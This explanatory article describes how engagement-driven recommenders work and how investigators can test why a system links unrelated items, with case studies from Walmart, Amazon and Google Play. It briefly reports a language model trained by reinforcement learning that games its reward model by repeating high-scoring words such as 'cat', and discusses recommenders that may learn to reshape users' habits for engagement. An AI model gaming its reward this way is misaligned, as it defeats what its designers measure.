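# Why engagement-driven recommenders link unrelated content, and how to test whether a link is a learned strategy

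## How a recommender chooses, and what would count as a strategy

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as videos, songs, products, posts or accounts to follow. Automated recommenders appeared in the early 1990s with GroupLens, which selected articles for readers of the Usenet discussion network. Online shops, most visibly Amazon, adopted the idea later that decade. Most services now tune their recommenders to increase engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes or purchases.

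Engagement-driven recommenders sometimes recommend one item because of another, even though people who know both items can't name a subject or purpose that the items share. For example, a person watches a video about sourdough (the seed item) and is then recommended a recording of rain. Such an unrelated link can have several causes. A strategy that the system learned without anyone intending it would matter much more than the others, because the system would be gaining engagement by changing people. Telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of how the system chooses what to recommend.

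### One recommendation, step by step

X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, gives a fairly complete account of the steps in the notes to the published code of its "For You" feed. When a user opens the feed, the system loads the user's recent engagements and the accounts the user follows. It then gathers two sets of candidates, recent posts by followed accounts and posts by everyone else. To find the second set, one neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and a search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

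This gathering stage, which engineers call retrieval, eliminates most candidates. At LinkedIn, it cuts hundreds of millions of posts to 2,000 within a few milliseconds, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025).

A heavier model then works on the survivors. For each post, X's ranking model estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, from a like, a reply or a pause over the post to a block or a report. The system combines them into one score:

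score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X gives the formula without the weights, but an example with invented weights shows how much they affect the ranking. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. A second post, with a 15% chance of a like, a 0.1% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, scores 0.16 and ranks lower. If a reply counted 1 instead of 10, the order would reverse. The model learns the probabilities in training, while people typically choose the weights.

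After scoring, the system lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last filter removes spam and violent material, and a separate module inserts advertisements. LinkedIn's feed has the same basic structure. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes several retrieval sources, a model that predicts each action, a weighted objective, and "additional business logic" on top.

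The service then logs what it showed and what the user did, and the log becomes training data. LinkedIn trained its earlier ranking model on individual showings of posts, each labelled with the resulting actions, but kept only a tenth of the showings that drew no click. The first training covered three weeks of data, and updates followed daily. Each day's recommendations therefore shape the data used to train the next day's. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop that can compound small distortions. Engineers add an outer loop around training when they choose between whole versions of a system by their results. LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.10% in live comparisons with the old one, and now serves most of the feed's traffic.

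X's ranking model scores each candidate against the user's history, independently of the other candidates, so an odd pair of items may appear side by side in a feed without being linked. A link exists only if engagement with one item raises the chance that the system will show the other.

### Learning from who used what

Collaborative filtering is the oldest way to make that connection and still the core of most systems. It predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of other users, with no information about what the items are. Its item-based version judges similarity by the items' audiences. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011) gives the premise that two items are similar if the same users tend to like and dislike them.

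Suppose a small site has eight viewers and four videos.

| Video | Viewers who watched it |
|---|---|
| Sourdough baking | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Rain sounds | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Bread knives compared | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Chess openings | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For simple watched-or-not data, it equals the number of shared viewers divided by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. Every audience here has four members, so the divisor is always four. Sourdough shares three viewers with rain (0.75), one with bread knives (0.25) and none with chess (0). Rain therefore ranks above bread knives for a sourdough viewer, even though the knives are more closely related to sourdough by subject.

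Real services have millions of users and items, and comparing raw audiences at that scale is slow and noisy, so they compress the data into embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers for a user or an item. The lists are fitted so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list, position by position, and adding up the products predicts engagement. Singular value decomposition, a classic method, finds the lists that reproduce the original table with the least error. Applied to the table above with two numbers per item, it gives sourdough and rain the same list, (1.41, 1.22), and gives knives and chess the list (1.41, −1.22). The first number is the same for all four items and reflects their equal popularity. The second separates two audiences, although nobody chose that meaning and the data has no label for what the members of each audience have in common.

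Compression has also strengthened the link. The sourdough and rain videos share three-quarters of their viewers, but their compressed representations are identical. Compressing further, to a single number per video, gives all four the value 1.41, so sourdough and chess match even though they have no viewers in common.

Such a system can link any two items because its arithmetic works for every pair and doesn't use subject matter. A search for the ten nearest items also returns ten items even when none of them is near. Popular items turn up especially often, since something that most people buy will share buyers with almost everything. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a correction that divides by the item's popularity. People choose how strongly to apply it, so results that look learned also depend on that choice.

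### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Many of the newest systems process content, but that may not remove this limitation. The platforms' own papers describe three notable changes.

Many recommendation models now treat a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence, and predict what comes next. Some do this by generating the next item's identifier. Engineers build this identifier, called a semantic ID, from the item's content as a short series of codes running from coarse to fine. At YouTube, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted Google's Gemini language model to generate the semantic ID of the video a user is likely to click next. The system is in production for both long videos and Shorts. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on semantic IDs, lists Google, Kuaishou and Meta as companies that also use them as inputs to conventional ranking models.

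Codes based on content alone were worse, however, so the PLUM team added a training term that pulls together the codes of videos that people often watch together and pushes others apart. In a test of simplified models, removing that term cut the share of cases in which the right video was among the top ten predictions from 14.4% to 12.6%. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes codes built from captions, speech, images and pairs of videos whose audiences overlap. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes combining content with "business-specific item relations" for the company's shopping service. Two videos with similar codes may therefore have similar content, shared viewers, or both, and the code does not record which.

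Some feeds also use language models directly. Ramanujam and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to produce embeddings of LinkedIn members and posts from text alone. Before fine-tuning, the model's top ten included 24% of the posts that LinkedIn's final ranking model preferred, compared with 7% for random choice. Training on five million engagement records raised this to 42%. Because the ranking model itself predicts engagement, the improvement reflects closer agreement with behaviour more than a better representation of topics. LinkedIn also tried a language model as the final ranker but gave it up. According to Hertel and colleagues, it never beat the existing system in live use, partly because the strength of a relationship between two members is hard to express in a prompt.

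The last change is in training, where some deployed recommenders now use reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts itself to earn a reward. De Pasquale and colleagues' description of this method as largely experimental in the field looks out of date. OneRec, which is trained partly this way, handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps by mid-2025. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists further systems at Taobao, JD and Pinterest that use reinforcement learning or a related method based on preferences, although the engineers of one Taobao system found the gain marginal and did not deploy it. Reinforcement learning need not involve long-range planning, though the term suggests it. In the set-up that Chen and colleagues study, the reward depends only on whether the model proposed the item the user chose next. A system's horizon, meaning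 how many future steps it counts, therefore can't be inferred from the name of its training method.

### Four explanations of an unrelated link

Return to the viewer who watched a sourdough video and got rain.

People may have created the link, either on purpose or as a by-product of a design choice. An editor may have promoted the recording, an advertiser may have paid for the slot, or a rule for variety may have pushed a second baking video down. Publishing code does not settle such questions. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media-research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that X released only part of its code and mentions accusations that its owner, Elon Musk, had increased his own reach. A human cause is more likely if the link starts or stops on the date of a rule change, reaches users whose histories have little in common, or is missing from the model's scores before the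 rules apply.

The link may instead come from an error in the system's measure of similarity. For example, the one-number embedding places sourdough and chess together even though nothing in the records connects them. Larger systems have subtler errors. In folding, mishandled missing data makes unconnected groups overlap. Hub items sit close to very many others because of the geometry of the embedding space. Item codes can also cause errors, since about 3% of videos in the PLUM test lacked a unique code. An error is more likely if the logs show few or no shared users and the link disappears when engineers retrain the model with longer embeddings or a different random start.

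The four-video example illustrates a link explained by a shared audience. Viewers 1, 2 and 3 might all have a new baby, bake at odd hours and play rain at bedtime. The link would then be accurate, and would seem strange only because the common factor is in the viewers rather than the videos. Evidence for this would be more shared users in the raw logs than chance predicts, among people who found both videos without the recommender's help. That condition is needed because recommendations can themselves create a shared audience. If an error puts rain after sourdough for a month, some viewers will click, the two audiences will overlap, and the next version of the model will learn the link from that overlap. The number of shared users doesn't show whether the overlap or the recommendation came first, so a test also needs the dates of the views and how viewers reached each video.

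The remaining explanation is a learned strategy, in which the link persists because showing it changes users, or changes who uses the system, in a way that brings more engagement later. Evidence for this is harder to obtain. The system would choose the rain recording over something more likely to be clicked now. Viewers randomly assigned to receive the recording would engage more in the following weeks than viewers who were not. The link would also weaken if engineers stopped later engagement from influencing training and the choice between versions. Each of these observations is weak evidence alone. For example, a pleasant recording might bring people back even if that effect played no part in its selection.

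### What makes a pattern a strategy

An unintended strategy is a learned pattern of recommendations that gains engagement by changing users or the audience, and that the designers did not specify. Designers may specify a goal, such as more return visits, but a strategy that reaches it by changing people's habits is still unintended if nobody specified that method.

Suppose the knife review has a 30% chance of a click now and doesn't change the viewer's habits, so they make an average of 4.0 further clicks that week. The rain has a 20% chance of a click now, but viewers who get it start opening the app at bedtime and make an average of 4.5 further clicks. The expected totals are 4.3 clicks for the knives and 4.7 for the rain. Training that counts only the immediate response will favour the knives. If later clicks also count, either in the training target or in the choice between versions of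 the recommender, the pattern of recommending rain after sourdough will tend to grow stronger because of the new bedtime habit.

If the rain instead has a 40% chance of an immediate click, the recommender chooses it for that reason alone. The viewer still forms the same habit and the service still gets the same later clicks, but the habit is a side effect and doesn't explain why the link exists. This distinction causes most of the difficulty in the later tests, because an observer outside the company sees the same recommendation and the same change in the viewer in both cases.

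A feed can change its audience without changing any individual user. If it bores occasional users until they leave, average engagement rises because the remaining users were already more engaged. A pattern of recommendations that persisted because these users left would also meet the definition of a strategy.

Calling a pattern a strategy is a claim about why it persists. Training makes small adjustments to a great many numbers in the model and keeps those that raise a measured quantity, which requires no awareness, intent or stored plan. Biologists use "strategy" in the same sense when they describe how some desert plants spread germination over several years. We can test whether a pattern is a strategy in this sense without determining what happens inside the system.

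Designers' surprise at a recommender's behaviour is much weaker evidence of a strategy than it may seem. Chen and colleagues took recommenders that had learned from logged choices and trained them further with reinforcement learning. The top of the ranking improved, as intended, but further down the models got worse on all five datasets. On office products, the share of cases in which the user's next item appeared among the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. This happened because training penalised every plausible item the user did not choose, and the penalties spread to similar users for whom the item was right. Adding one term to the training formula recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points lost and kept the gain at the top. The data were old Amazon reviews, so no user could have responded to anything the model did. The models had therefore learned a systematic pattern of recommendations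 that nobody planned, in a setting where a strategy was impossible.

In a smaller case, LinkedIn's ranking model learned during training to use how long a member had spent on other posts in the same session, information that is unavailable when it ranks a live feed. This made the model overfit, and LinkedIn's engineers fixed the problem by shuffling the posts within each session. The shortcut exploited a flaw in the training data and did not depend on any change in the members.

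## Showing that the link is real and was not put there by people

A complaint about an unrelated link usually begins with one person's screenshot. Before trying to explain the link, investigators have to show that people see no connection between the items and that the system shows one because of the other. They should keep the number of users the items share separate from both questions. If they treated a shared audience as proof that two items are related, they would exclude every link that came from a shared audience without examining it.

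### Judging whether two items are unrelated

People have to make this judgement, because, as *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) argues, nobody can measure the quality of a semantic similarity between two items without a user. An investigator therefore shows raters a set of pairs and asks what connects each one. The raters should not know which pairs the system linked. A reasonable set might mix 50 suspected links with 50 pairs that clearly belong together and 50 random pairs. The random pairs matter because people are good at inventing connections. If raters find a reason for a third of the random pairs, then finding one for bread and rain is only weak evidence that the two are related.

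The wording of the question put to raters also matters, because items can belong together without being similar. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) gives the example of a pen and paper, which are not similar but are related because a letter requires both. Raters asked only whether two items are similar would reject such a link, even though it makes sense to shoppers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026) separates substitutes, which meet the same need, from complements, which people use together. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) uses a four-way scale of exact match, substitute, complement and irrelevant. Its participants' judgements did not differ significantly from the labels fixed in advance. This gives some support for reusing the scale, although failing to find a difference is weaker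 evidence than showing agreement.

Raters can also disagree for good reasons. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (Anderton, Metrikov and colleagues, 2018) estimates similarity from a modest number of human assessments, without assuming that every comparison has an answer or that everyone perceives similarity the same way. The parent of a newborn may see why a sourdough viewer gets rain sounds, while another baker may not. It makes sense to keep the individual ratings, allow "can't tell" as an answer, and recruit some raters from each item's own audience.

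Software can screen far more pairs than raters can by comparing embeddings of the items' text or images, but the similarity scores can't be interpreted without a baseline. *Latent Structure Mining with Contrastive Modality Fusion for Multimedia Recommendation* (2021) compares the average similarity of all items in several shopping datasets with that of items bought by the same user. For clothing, image similarity averaged 0.22 across all items and 0.40 across items with a buyer in common. Text similarity averaged 0.42 and 0.58. A score of 0.42 would therefore be typical of any pair if it came from text, but typical of a shared-buyer pair if it came from images. The figures also show that items with a shared audience usually have similar content, so a pair with many shared users and low content similarity needs explaining.

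The embeddings for this test must come from a model trained without engagement data, which rules out YouTube's video codes and LinkedIn's fine-tuned text embeddings.

### Comparing the seed with others like it

Suppose an investigator opens the sourdough video in 200 fresh sessions and the rain recording appears among the recommendations in 30 of them, or 15%. That rate is hard to interpret until the investigator also records how often the rain recording appears after other seed videos. Baking videos of similar age, length, language and popularity make good comparisons.

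link strength = share of sessions showing B after seed A − average share showing B after the matched seeds

If the rain follows the matched videos 14% of the time, the link strength is one percentage point. Random variation in 200 sessions is about five points either way, so there is no evidence that the sourdough video matters. The system may be recommending rain to everyone who watches baking. If the rain follows the matched videos only 1% of the time, the link strength is 14 points and the link is almost certainly real. Testing similarly popular seed videos on other subjects can show whether the rain follows baking in particular or everything.

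The sessions have to start from comparable histories, because the system uses those histories too. On a live platform, this requires sock-puppet accounts, automated or staffed test accounts that imitate users. The test should also use new data. In a large catalogue some pairs will look odd by chance, and those are the pairs people notice, so the observation that raised the suspicion can't also confirm it.

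### Measuring the shared audience with lift

Raw counts of shared users favour popular items. Lift corrects for this by dividing the observed number of shared users by the number that chance would give:

lift = shared users ÷ (users of A × users of B ÷ all users)

On a service with 1,000,000 users, item A has 10,000 users and item B has 2,000. B's users make up 0.2% of all users, so if the two audiences were independent, about 0.2% of A's users, or 20 people, would also use B. In the logs, 120 of them did. The table compares this pair with two others.

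| Pair | Audience sizes | Shared users by chance | Shared users in the logs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10,000 and 2,000 | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| A and a hit | 10,000 and 400,000 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 1.05 |
| Two obscure items | 50 and 50 | 0.0025 | 1 | 400 |

The hit shares 35 times as many users with A as B does. But B has a much higher lift with A, and the hit's overlap with A is almost what its popularity alone would produce.

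The obscure pair has the highest lift but the weakest evidence, because the entire figure comes from one person who used both items. Any one such pair has about a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a user by luck. But a catalogue with 10,000 equally obscure items contains about 50 million pairs, so some 125,000 of them would share at least one user by luck, each with a lift of 400 or more.

An investigator therefore needs to know both an overlap's lift and how far the overlap exceeds the normal range of chance. For A and B, the overlap expected by chance is 20 users and typically varies by about 4 or 5, so 120 is far outside the range. The hit's surplus of 200 users is also unlikely to be luck, since its overlap would vary by only about 49 users by chance, but the surplus is too small to explain a strong link. A common remedy for small counts is to add a constant to the top and bottom of the fraction.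 With a constant of 10, the lift of A and B falls from 6 to 4.3, the hit stays at 1.05, and the obscure pair falls from 400 to 1.1.

The choice of "all users" can reverse the result. Suppose A and B are both in Portuguese, and only 50,000 of the million users understand it. If we count only those 50,000, chance would give 400 shared users, so the actual 120 would be a lift of 0.3. People who use A would then be less likely to use B than chance predicts. The total should include only users who could plausibly have come across both items in the period under study.

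### What one observation could not settle

On 13 April 2011, Mike Ananny was installing Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, on his Android phone. The store's list of related apps began with Sex Offender Search, a free app for finding offenders nearby. Ananny, a postdoctoral scholar at Microsoft Research, described this in *The Atlantic*, and Boing Boing's *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men and apps for sex offenders?* (2011) covered it two days later. His essay, which also appears as Xtra's *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*, considers the possible causes one at a time.

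He thought it unlikely that many people had downloaded both apps, given their different audiences. A human curator might have paired them, but he felt that would reveal more about the curator than about the apps. The store listed Grindr under "Social" and Sex Offender Search under "Lifestyle", so software might have treated those categories as close, but both contained many other apps. Software might instead have matched words in the descriptions, but the only word he found in common was "sex", which also appeared in an app called Marine Biology.

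Ananny could not decide between these explanations. The Eticas Foundation later noted that nobody outside Google could verify the cause because Google does not publish its algorithms. It also said Ananny had concluded that an algorithm was probably at fault, but he makes no claim that firm in the essay.

One phone on one day could not show whether the link was specific to Grindr. The store might have listed Sex Offender Search beside hundreds of other free apps, which an outsider could have tested by checking twenty of them. Ananny's argument that shared downloaders did not explain the link was also weaker than it looks, because he based it on what the apps were for. If one of the apps had few users at the time, a small number of shared phones could have produced a high lift. Both apps also located people near the phone's owner. Ananny did not consider this shared function as an explanation,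 though software comparing app descriptions could have detected it. Only Google, however, could have supplied the download counts or a record of editorial changes.

Word matching does cause links of this kind. In 2006, Amazon's search page asked customers who searched for "abortion" whether they meant "adoption", and one customer took this for an editorial position. Consumerist's *Amazon Recommends Adoption Over Abortion* (2006) quotes Amazon's spokeswoman, who said the suggestion came from spelling-correction software combined with past customer behaviour. The words look alike, and many customers who searched for one had also searched for the other. Finding one cause of a link therefore doesn't rule out a second.

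### A link that nobody chose

The Walmart case of January 2006 began with equally little information, but an explanation later came from inside the company. Walmart's website sold a DVD box set of the "Planet of the Apes" television series. Under "similar items", the page listed four films about Martin Luther King, the actress Dorothy Dandridge, the boxer Jack Johnson and the singer Tina Turner. All four are Black Americans, and the pairing with a series about apes looked like a racist insult.

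The blog Firedoglake posted the page on the afternoon of Thursday 5 January, according to a newspaper report that CorpWatch reposted. Another large blog had the story two minutes later, and Walmart learned of it when a reporter called. That evening the company removed the offensive combinations and announced that it would shut down its entire film recommendation system. The food workers' union UFCW published Walmart's statement alongside a demand for an independent investigation. In the statement, Walmart said the site was "mapping seemingly random combinations of titles." As evidence, the company pointed out that "Home Alone" and "The Powerpuff Girls" also led to films with African American themes. The Mail & Guardian's *Wal-Mart 'heartsick' after website glitch* (2006) reported that a spokesman said the cause was still unclear.

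By Friday the explanation had changed to human error, according to a news story copied in the blog post *more reasons to hate wal mart* (2006). The Skanner (2006) carried the Associated Press's fuller account from Carter Cast, the president of walmart.com. Walmart employees assigned each film to "item display groups", such as science fiction, and software linked the films within a group, whereas Amazon based its recommendations on customers' behaviour. Before the previous year's King holiday, a manager who wanted to promote the King documentary bundled it with the three other films and placed the bundle in the group for boxed sets instead of a narrower one. The software then linked the four films to more than 260 boxed sets, including a Hitchcock collection and "Doctor Zhivago". Cast said the links might have been there for a year.

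One careless assignment created more than a thousand pairings, and no person had chosen the one that caused the scandal. Cast noted that a shop with 25,000 DVDs has millions of possible combinations. There are about 312 million possible pairs, so even a one-in-a-million coincidence would occur hundreds of times. The public saw the worst of them because bloggers pass on the pairings that shock people.

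Walmart's first explanation should have looked doubtful from the start. A random fault would scatter links across the catalogue, but in the company's own examples, films with African American themes appeared repeatedly under different seeds. A comparison with matched seeds would have revealed the pattern quickly. Anyone who opened the pages of twenty other boxed sets would probably have found the King documentary on many of them. The link strength between "Planet of the Apes" and the documentary would then have been close to zero, and "boxed set" would have been the obvious common factor.

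Cast's account is the company's version of its own mistake and may be incomplete. The Mail & Guardian also reported that a surfing documentary and the King film led to the same list of fantasy films, including "The Polar Express". Another overly broad group could have caused this, but the published explanation covers only the boxed sets. The explanation does rule out a learned strategy in this case, because the software that made the links did not learn from engagement. Whether the software learns from engagement is worth establishing early in any inquiry.

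### Payments, pranks and campaigns

Companies can also pay to have an item shown in an odd place. E-Commerce Times' *A Week of E-Commerce SNAFUs* reports that publishers once paid Amazon $10,000 a book to feature their titles on its home page. After *The New York Times* revealed this, Amazon promised to tell customers which promotions were paid for. A platform's staff can check a suspected link against the advertising records. Outsiders can look for a disclosure label and check whether the link disappears when the advertising campaign ends.

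The wording of a recommendation is poor evidence of its origin. In December 2002, Amazon's page for a book by the television preacher Pat Robertson carried the line that customers who wear clothes also shop for clean underwear. Christianity Today (2002), in *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out*, attributes that line to Amazon itself. The same page had also listed a gay sex manual among the items that the book's customers shopped for. Amazon removed the manual, and its spokeswoman said that an investigation had found the result did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items. Christianity Today took this to mean tampering. That may be right, but her statement would also be true if a much smaller number of visitors, pranksters or not, had produced the result on a page with little traffic. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which reproduces a CNET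 report, describes the list as the product of software that tracked what visitors browsed and bought.

A similar prank in 2011 required no access to the software. Amazon's page for a memoir by Christine O'Donnell recommended a warlock costume for children and a guide to witchcraft. O'Donnell, a former Senate candidate, had run an advertisement denying that she was a witch. According to The Advocate (2011), users made these suggestions through features that let customers recommend and tag products.

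Some links remain unexplained. In 2008, Amazon emailed readers of the Christian author Mark D. Roberts to say that people who had bought or rated his books had also bought a guide to threesomes. The guide was not due out until 12 March, so any buyers must have ordered in advance and were probably few. A small number of buyers, a prank or a catalogue error could each explain the link. A reader recalled in a comment on Roberts' blog that Amazon had confused the religious writer John Piper with a namesake who wrote about bird flu. It therefore helps to check that the catalogue has the right author before running any statistics.

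Coordinated users are harder to detect than pranksters because they may be numerous, sincere and real. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies groups who deliberately engage with content they think a platform suppresses. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. In the paper's model, users can report preferences through their behaviour that differ from their true ones. The recommender compresses the table of reported preferences with singular value decomposition, the method that produced the short embeddings in the sourdough example. Each number in those embeddings has a weight, called a singular value, that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The recommender discards any number whose weight is at or below a fixed limit, so a small group's unusual tastes can disappear from the compressed table.

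A small example shows how a campaign can reverse this. Nine viewers each rate a popular video 1, and two others each rate a niche video 1. The singular values are 3 for the popular video and 1.41 for the niche one. If the limit is 1.6, the system discards the smaller value and recommends the popular video to all eleven people. Now suppose four of the nine help by rating the niche video 0.7. The smaller singular value rises to 1.65, so the system keeps it and recommends the niche video to the two viewers who like it, while the nine still get the popular one. If the helpers had rated the niche video 1.2, the system would have treated them as niche viewers. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a boost improves recommendations if it is large enough for the system to keep the niche taste but small enough that the system doesn't treat the helpers as niche viewers. They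 also provide an algorithm for finding a suitable size.

The two videos now have four viewers in common where they had none, and this side effect matters to an investigator. Raters would call the videos unrelated, the logs would show genuine accounts, and a larger campaign could raise the lift substantially. Total engagement would rise too. Fedorova and colleagues point out that a platform seeking engagement benefits from a protest against its own algorithm, because the protesters interact more than they otherwise would. A rise in engagement after an odd link appears is therefore not evidence that the link is a strategy the system learned.

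It is less clear how often this happens. When the team surveyed 100 platform users, 32 said they had deliberately engaged or avoided engaging with something to influence other people's feeds, though they may not have coordinated with anyone or succeeded. The team also trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books using data from Goodreads, a site where readers log what they read, and simulated a campaign to promote ten niche books. The campaign clearly improved recommendations for the readers who would want those books and barely affected overall accuracy. But it enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, a turnout few real movements could expect. The best clues to such a campaign are probably a sudden burst of engagement from people with no earlier interest in the item and public posts asking for it.

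### Deliberate exploration

The last designed cause, exploration, is the easiest to confuse with a learned strategy. A system that recommends only what resembles a user's past activity collects no data on what else the user might like, so engineers make it show some unfamiliar topics. *Don't Waste It* (2025) notes that exploration improves long-term engagement but is often believed to worsen the near-term experience. An exploratory recommendation may therefore give up a likely click now for more engagement later. The rain recording in the earlier example of a strategy made the same trade, but in exploration the designers specified the method.

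Google has published unusually detailed accounts of how this can produce unrelated links. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a short-video platform with billions of users. The engineers divided its videos into 761 topic clusters and asked a language model to name a new interest for a person who had recently watched videos from two of them. In the paper's sample prompt, the two clusters are buses and tropical fruit, and the answer is sharks, dolphins and the ocean. A viewer who didn't know how the system worked could reasonably suspect many other causes for such a link.

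The engineers ran the model in advance on all 579,121 ordered pairs of the 761 clusters, including each cluster paired with itself, and stored the outputs in a table. When a user arrives, the system samples two items from the user's recent history and looks up their clusters in the table to find a new one. A conventional recommender then picks a video from that new cluster. An employee could trace the shark to its row in the table within minutes. However, some odd jumps may originate with viewers, because the engineers had fine-tuned the model on 7,610 examples of real users who moved successfully from two old interests to a new one.

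Soon after the system went into production, its engineers Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that, for difficult combinations of clusters, the model produced new interests with no logical connection to the user's existing ones. They first added more training examples, but the novelty measures in live tests barely changed. They then tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for topics that a second model expected users to like. After 5,000 steps, the share of answers in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept proposing high-reward words such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys" whatever the user had watched. The model had learned a shortcut, but the shortcut exploited the second model's scores and did not require any viewer to change.

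The deployed version samples five times as many suggestions as before and keeps those that another language model rates highest. That model learned to rate suggestions from users' responses to earlier ones. Viewers watched more of what this version recommended, though its recommendations were slightly less novel. People decided that the system should explore, but engagement now helps determine which links it keeps. An investigator who finds an exploration label on a link therefore knows how the link began but still has to find out why the system kept it.

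The newest design, described in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does not use the table. A language model writes a short description of each user's interests and proposes three new topics for each existing one. At each request, the system picks one existing interest and one new topic at random. In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Videos from the new topics were shown 40.91% less often than videos from existing interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The paper takes this as a sign that the ranking model undervalues unfamiliar content. The watch rate could also be higher because the ranking model selected only the most appealing unfamiliar videos.

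The paper also reports that people who watched one of these recommendations came back more often afterwards. They may already have been keener users, so the comparison can't show that the recommendation caused the extra visits. Because the topic is chosen at random, engineers could run a fairer test by comparing users who got a given topic with similar users who could have got it but didn't.

The same randomness helps to identify exploration. Under exploration, two accounts with identical histories should receive different new topics, and one account's topics should change from visit to visit, whereas the 2024 table would return the same result for the same pair of clusters every time. The company can check more directly, because both live tests of the new systems kept a control group without them. A link that is just as strong in such a group must come from something else.

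## Checking for errors in learned similarity

Once an investigator knows that a link is real and that no person put it there, the next possible cause to check is an error in the system's measure of similarity. The usual sign of an error is a high similarity score for a pair whose lift, the ratio of shared users to the number expected by chance, is about 1 or lower. Lift should be calculated from logs that predate the link, because the link itself can raise the lift.

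### Folding

Folding is the accidental overlap of unconnected groups of users and items in the embedding space. *Folding* (Xin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2017) traces it to improper handling of missing data. Most of the table of users and items is blank, and a blank may mean that the user disliked the item or never came across it. Google's course page *Softmax training* gives an example from YouTube, where most viewers watch videos in one language. The model learns how videos within each language relate to each other, but may not learn how far apart to put the Portuguese and Korean videos. *Deezer Research @RecSys 2017* (Tran, 2017) gives children's films and horror films as another pair that can overlap.

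Suppose users 1 and 2 like only items a and b, and users 3 and 4 like only c and d. Of the 16 possible pairs of a user and an item, 8 are likes and 8 are blank. The model has one number for each user and each item, and it predicts a like by multiplying the user's number by the item's. Training on the likes alone pushes those 8 products toward 1. If every number is 1, the error is zero. But the predictions for the blanks are then also 1, so the model recommends c to fans of a as strongly as it recommends b. Google notes that for a table of any size, predicting 1 for every pair gives the lowest possible error when training counts only the likes.

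Whether the two groups overlap depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Setting users 3 and 4 and items c and d to −1 fits the likes equally well, since −1 × −1 = 1, but the prediction for c among fans of a becomes −1. Both outcomes are equally likely here. The size of the numbers is also arbitrary. If users 1 and 2 have the value 2 and items a and b have 0.5, their products are still 1, but c now scores 2 × 1 = 2 with user 1 and outranks both items that the user likes. Good and spurious recommendations can therefore appear together at the top of a list, which Xin and colleagues say is common in otherwise effective models.

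The standard repair is to treat blanks as weak evidence of dislike:

error = Σ over likes (1 − prediction)² + w × Σ over blanks (prediction)²

With w = 0.1, setting every number to 1 produces an error of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The model can reduce this to 0.73 by shrinking its predictions to 0.91, but with one number per item, c may still tie with b. With two numbers, the first group can have the list (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Every like then gets a prediction of 1 and every blank gets 0, so the error is zero and the link disappears. Without the penalty, the extra number would not be enough, because giving everyone (1, 0) would also fit all the likes.

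Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Training on Very Large Corpora via Gramian Estimation*, tested this penalty at Google on a much larger problem, training a neural network on 490 million links between 5.3 million pages of the English Wikipedia. The model gave each page a list of numbers, and the product of two lists was supposed to be 1 if one page linked to the other and 0 otherwise. With a penalty weight of 10, random pairs of pages soon scored close to 0. With a weight of 0.01, many random pairs had high scores, and accuracy on links held back from training was about a hundred times lower. Linked pairs scored close to 1 in both versions, so an engineer who checked only the model's fit to known links could have missed the problem.

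That result suggests a quick test, in which an investigator draws several thousand random user-item pairs with no recorded engagement and compares their scores with those of real engagements. If the two ranges overlap heavily, the model is probably folding. The investigator can then retrain it with more weight on pairs with no recorded engagement and check whether the suspected link weakens while links that raters consider sensible remain.

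Xin and colleagues define a metric for the severity of folding in a trained system and evaluate it on synthetic and real data. They find that tuning a recommender for the usual measures of success can increase folding. Those measures count how many good items reach the top of a list and how high they rank, so they penalize a horror film in a child's list no more than a cartoon the child didn't watch, although a parent would see a large difference. Where the groups are obvious, as with languages, a cruder test is also useful, which is to measure the share of each user's top ten that comes from a group the user has never touched.

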